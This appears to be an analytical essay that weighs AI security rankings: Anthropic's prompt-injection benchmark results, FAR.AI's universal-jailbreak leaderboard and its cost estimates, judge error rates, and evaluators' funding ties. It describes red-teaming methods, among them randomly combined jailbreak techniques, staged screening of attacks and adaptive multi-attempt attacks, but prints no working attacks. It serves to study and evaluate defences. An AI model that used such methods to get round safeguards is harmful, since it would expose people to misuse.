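With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol, so Sol's was about 15 times as high. The published 0.2% could be rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%, which puts the ratio between 12 and 21. With 15 attempts, Sol's rate was 10 times as high. Even allowing for rounding, the ratio falls with more attempts, while the gap rises from 2.9 to 18 percentage points. Opus 5 has the lower rate either way, but a headline that says "15 times" or "10 times" means little without the number of attempts.

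The ratio falls partly because no rate can exceed 100%. If every attempt were independent, the one-attempt rates would grow to about 3% and 38% after 15 attempts, a ratio of about 13. The published rates are lower, so successes must cluster in certain scenarios.

The results stop at 15 attempts and cannot safely be extrapolated to more persistent attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

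A published ranking may not make clear who ran the tests. Anthropic writes that it evaluated the Claude models itself, but does not say who evaluated the others. The Decoder describes the results as coming from a test by Gray Swan, which a reader could easily take to mean that Gray Swan ran all the tests. If Anthropic also tested its competitors' models, all the results came from a company with a stake in the ranking.

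The choice of attacks could also bias the ranking. Contestants found the attacks in 28 new scenarios, and after removing duplicates, Anthropic and its partners kept 1,130 that "showed high transferability across target models". This should reduce the problem of attacks that exploit one model's quirks, but it can favour models with unusual weaknesses. Suppose there were ten target models, three of them from Anthropic, and the rule was to keep any attack that worked on at least five. The rule would keep an attack that worked on all seven of the other models and no Claude model, but drop one that worked only on the three Claude models. Anthropic does not list the target models or the threshold, so readers can't tell how much this affects the ranking.

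Anthropic discloses that the contest included Gemini 3.1 Pro and that Gemini's result is therefore not directly comparable. This implies that the attacks were not found on Opus 5 or Sol, though the targets may have included older models from the same developers. Anthropic does not say whether it had received any of the 1,130 attacks before it finished training Opus 5. The partners in the earlier Arena contest received the attacks on their own models.

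The settings are less of a concern. All the models used extended thinking. Anthropic ran Claude without additional safeguards, while the competitors ran on their public services, which may have had some, so these safeguards cannot explain Claude's lead. The same was true in Anthropic's earlier contest with Opus 4.8.

Anthropic doesn't describe the judge for this benchmark, and its text gives no margins of error, but the number of scenarios gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the score is a plain average over the 28 scenarios, 2.0% could mean that attackers beat Opus 5 in one scenario 56% of the time and never in the other 27. For Mythos 5, 2.6% could mean 73% in one scenario. The order of the three leading Claude models could therefore depend on a single scenario. Sol's 20.0% is equivalent to failing every time in five to six scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to one unlucky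 choice of scenario.

The card reports results for competitors' models only on this fixed set of attacks. In the next section, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security" and reports tests, run only on Claude, in which attackers refine their methods. In the coding test, with thinking on and no safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in seven. Sonnet 5 also did better in the browser test without safeguards, so even the ranking of Anthropic's own models depends on the test.

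Anthropic had also just retired an earlier benchmark from Gray Swan because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It introduced the replacement with Sonnet 5. Claude did well on both, so the switch does not look like an attempt to hide a poor result.

The card gives good evidence that Opus 5 resisted these 1,130 attacks much better than Sol did, but it does not establish that Opus 5 would be ten times as hard for a skilled attacker to hijack. The best check would be for Gray Swan or one of the government institutes to rerun the attacks on both models and publish the results separately for each source model.

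### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's ranking concerns jailbreaks, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit tested four proprietary models on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if the same technique worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

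They built the attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester designed another 500. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full 72.

Sixty-three of the random attacks and 385 of the tester's attacks were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, compared with 18 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals for the share of random attacks that were universal are about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1% to 3% for Gemini. Many attacks share techniques, so the true intervals are wider, but the order of these two models is probably not due to chance.

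The tester's choices might have reflected experience with particular models, but the random attacks produced the same ranking. A larger concern is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so leaving them out probably overstates the robustness of Fable 5 and Sol more than that of the other two. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes the test as deliberately not the hardest possible.

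The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, made by the developer of one of the top-ranked models. FAR.AI's own staff labelled 600 answers to check it. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and not count as universal, so the counts of universal attacks for Grok and Gemini may well be too low.

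The judge's miss rate for the two leaders is unknown. The labelled answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models, and the 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks for the judge to miss in the final count. The staff had at first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successful attacks, all missed by the judge, but reversed all five in a second, blind review. That review covered only answers on which people and the judge had disagreed, so changes could only improve the judge's measured accuracy, which rose from 86% to 89%. A lenient judge could have missed some successful attacks on Sol, but it would have had to miss a great many to reduce hundreds of universal jailbreaks to zero.

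FAR.AI's headline is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $58, which is the money FAR.AI spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also model two kinds of attacker who search until they find one that works:

| Way of estimating the cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
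|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Money spent per universal jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 |
| Attacker who tries each attack on a few requests first (median of five domains) | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Attacker who tests every attack in full (median of five domains) | $925 | $3,300 | over $14,200 |

The ranking is the same in every row. But the lower limit on the leaders' cost is about 240 times Grok's cost in the top row and only 15 times in the bottom row, so the claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" depends on how the hypothetical attacker works.

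The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on what breaking Fable 5 or Sol would cost, not an estimate of that cost. It comes from a statistical rule for searches that find nothing. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the share that would work could still be as high as about three in 1,000. The limit is roughly the cost of finding one working attack at that rate. A longer search that also found nothing would raise the limit even if the models hadn't changed. The limit also assumes that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools and draws from the same pool of attacks.

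A reader worried only about biological weapons cannot use these counts to conclude that Grok 4.5, last overall, is weaker than the two leaders. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, so all four have the same limit of $14,200. The tester's attacks also produced none on Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement wrongly says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

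The announcement also describes the test conditions as identical, but they were only nearly identical. Fable 5 and Sol began with medium reasoning, while Grok and Gemini began with high. FAR.AI expects more reasoning to make models harder to jailbreak, so this difference would have put the leaders at a disadvantage. Gemini was tested two weeks before the others and had a lower length limit on its answers, though the limit may have cut off fewer than one answer in 1,000.

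Filters probably account for much of the leaders' success. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but under 3% of the chemical ones. Customers benefit from this protection if they get the same filters. However, Timm and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so a service that blocked every question about chemistry would look perfect on the chemical requests. The Artificial Analysis index, which also scores answers to harmless requests, would penalise such a service. A university chemistry department would need results for both harmful and harmless requests.

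FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appear, so readers should check the date on the live leaderboard before using the July figures. By November, Gray Swan was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

### FAR.AI's funders and ties

The technical report has no funding statement, and its acknowledgements name only two companies whose experts helped check the requests. Other FAR.AI publications disclose some of its funding. *FAR.AI Grant Program* discloses $12 million from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, for grants that FAR.AI makes to other researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces a larger sum from several sources.

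FAR.AI also sells consulting to AI developers. Under its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, it caps income from commercial developers at 10% of total revenue. It promises to disclose the actual share and to state in each publication whether the work was independent or informed by paid consulting. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but not agreements that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on public ones.

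These are fairly strong protections, but a reader still can't tell whether any of the four ranked developers is a client. The cap applies to all developers together, so the whole 10% could come from one of them. A developer with a good rank might already be a client, and one with a bad rank might become a client, so without names a reader can't predict how the financial interest would bias the ranking.

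### A test for a sponsorship effect

These checks can show that funding could have influenced a ranking, but not whether it did. To find out, a researcher could collect comparisons of the same two models by evaluators with different funders, and see whether a model does relatively better when its own developer pays. Oostrom's study compared results for the same pairs of drugs in this way.

Suppose an evaluator paid by model A's developer reports attack success rates of 4% for A and 8% for B, while an evaluator funded by neither developer reports 10% for A and 12% for B. B's rate is 2.0 times A's in the sponsored test and 1.2 times A's in the other, so the ratio is 1.67 times as large when A's developer pays. One such pair can't show that sponsorship caused the difference, since the evaluators may differ in many other ways, but an average over many pairs would be informative.

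For comparison j of a pair of models p on attack type t, the calculation can be written as:

ln(ASR_B / ASR_A) = μ_pt + β·F_j + e_j

The left side is A's advantage on a logarithmic scale, and μ is the usual advantage for that pair and type of attack. F is 1 if only A's developer paid, −1 if only B's did, and 0 if neither did or both paid equally. The sponsorship effect is β, and e is the remaining error. If β were zero, funding would make no difference on average. (The logarithm fails when a rate is zero, as with FAR.AI's two leaders, so a real analysis would need a model of the underlying counts.)

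The comparisons in each group must use the same model versions, reasoning settings, filters, type of attack and attempt budget. In the Opus 5 card, Opus 5's advantage over Sol is about 1.5 times as large with one attempt as with 15. Two impartial evaluators would therefore report different advantages if one published the card's one-attempt results and the other published its 15-attempt results.

Holding the attack type fixed also removes one way sponsors may gain, by paying for tests their models will do well on. The researcher could repeat the analysis without holding the attack type fixed. A larger effect in the second run would suggest that developers gain from choosing what to test.

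A researcher could record only whether, in each matched pair of tests, the sponsor's model did relatively better in the sponsored one. If sponsorship has no effect, this should happen half the time. If it really happens 70% of the time, the researcher needs about 50 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Gray Swan reports how well 54 models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological misuse, Artificial Analysis lists 56 models, and F5 added 16 to its leaderboards in August. But matched scores are harder to find because these evaluators use different attacks and settings. Funding data are even harder to find. The 2026 study of system cards traced the funders of hundreds of evaluations, but it did not match the results by model version and attack type.

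Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the kind of detail the test needs. In 2025, the nonprofit received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. A researcher comparing a Claude model with a GPT model could set F to 0.26, the difference between the two shares, instead of treating Transluce as unfunded.

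Even these disclosures can be incomplete. Transluce follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot prevent evaluators from being influenced by the hope of future access. Neither influence would appear in F. If most evaluators depend on one developer for access, they might all favour it slightly, and the difference between sponsored and other tests would be close to zero.

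Suitable pairs could take years to appear. Instead, two developers and a neutral foundation could each commission a comparison of the same two models, in the same two weeks and with the same attempt budget, from evaluators assigned by lot. They would register all three comparisons beforehand and publish them all afterwards. Repeating this across many pairs would give a clearer answer than existing rankings can, because developers could not pick evaluators whose methods suit them.

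### What agreement between evaluators shows

Until someone runs such a test, the best available check is to compare results from evaluators with different interests. F5 (2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 had entered its leaderboard at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's order. F5 sells security products and FAR.AI is a nonprofit, so it seems unlikely that both have a financial motive to favour Anthropic over xAI.

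This agreement makes a bias specific to one evaluator less likely. But with so few models, we should expect some agreement by chance. If FAR.AI's four models were ranked at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that Grok came last and one of the two leaders came first.

Agreement between rankings also means less when evaluators use the same attacks. FAR.AI adapted most of its techniques from public sources, and F5's security index measures vulnerability to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. If both rely heavily on well-known methods, a model trained against those methods will do well in both rankings but may still be vulnerable to new attacks.

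Correlated errors can greatly reduce the value of additional evaluators. If n evaluators' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined evidence is worth that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.8, two evaluators are worth 1.1 independent ones and five are worth 1.2. Nobody knows the correlation for AI rankings, but ties between evaluators suggest it is above zero. Gray Swan publishes its own tracker, supplied the attacks for Anthropic's benchmark and supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index. The UK AI Security Institute helped build Anthropic's benchmark and, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, held a conference with FAR.AI in 2025. Evaluators that share attacks, advisers or donors are more likely to make the same mistake, though these ties are not evidence of bias.

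Rankings can disagree because they test different things. Anthropic's benchmark puts Fable 5 far ahead of Sol, while FAR.AI's puts them level. It would be wrong to attribute the difference to Anthropic's interest in the result, because Anthropic's benchmark tests hidden instructions and FAR.AI's tests jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in OpenAI's own test, against 3.1% in Anthropic's. Each company's figures favor its own model, but OpenAI's figure is for attacks typed directly into the chat, not hidden instructions.

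When two evaluators rank the same two model versions differently, they can exchange attack sets. Each evaluator runs both sets on both models, using its own settings and judge. If the ranking changes with the attack set no matter who runs it, the attacks explain the disagreement. If the ranking changes with the evaluator, the disagreement comes from the settings or the judge, which the evaluators can exchange next.
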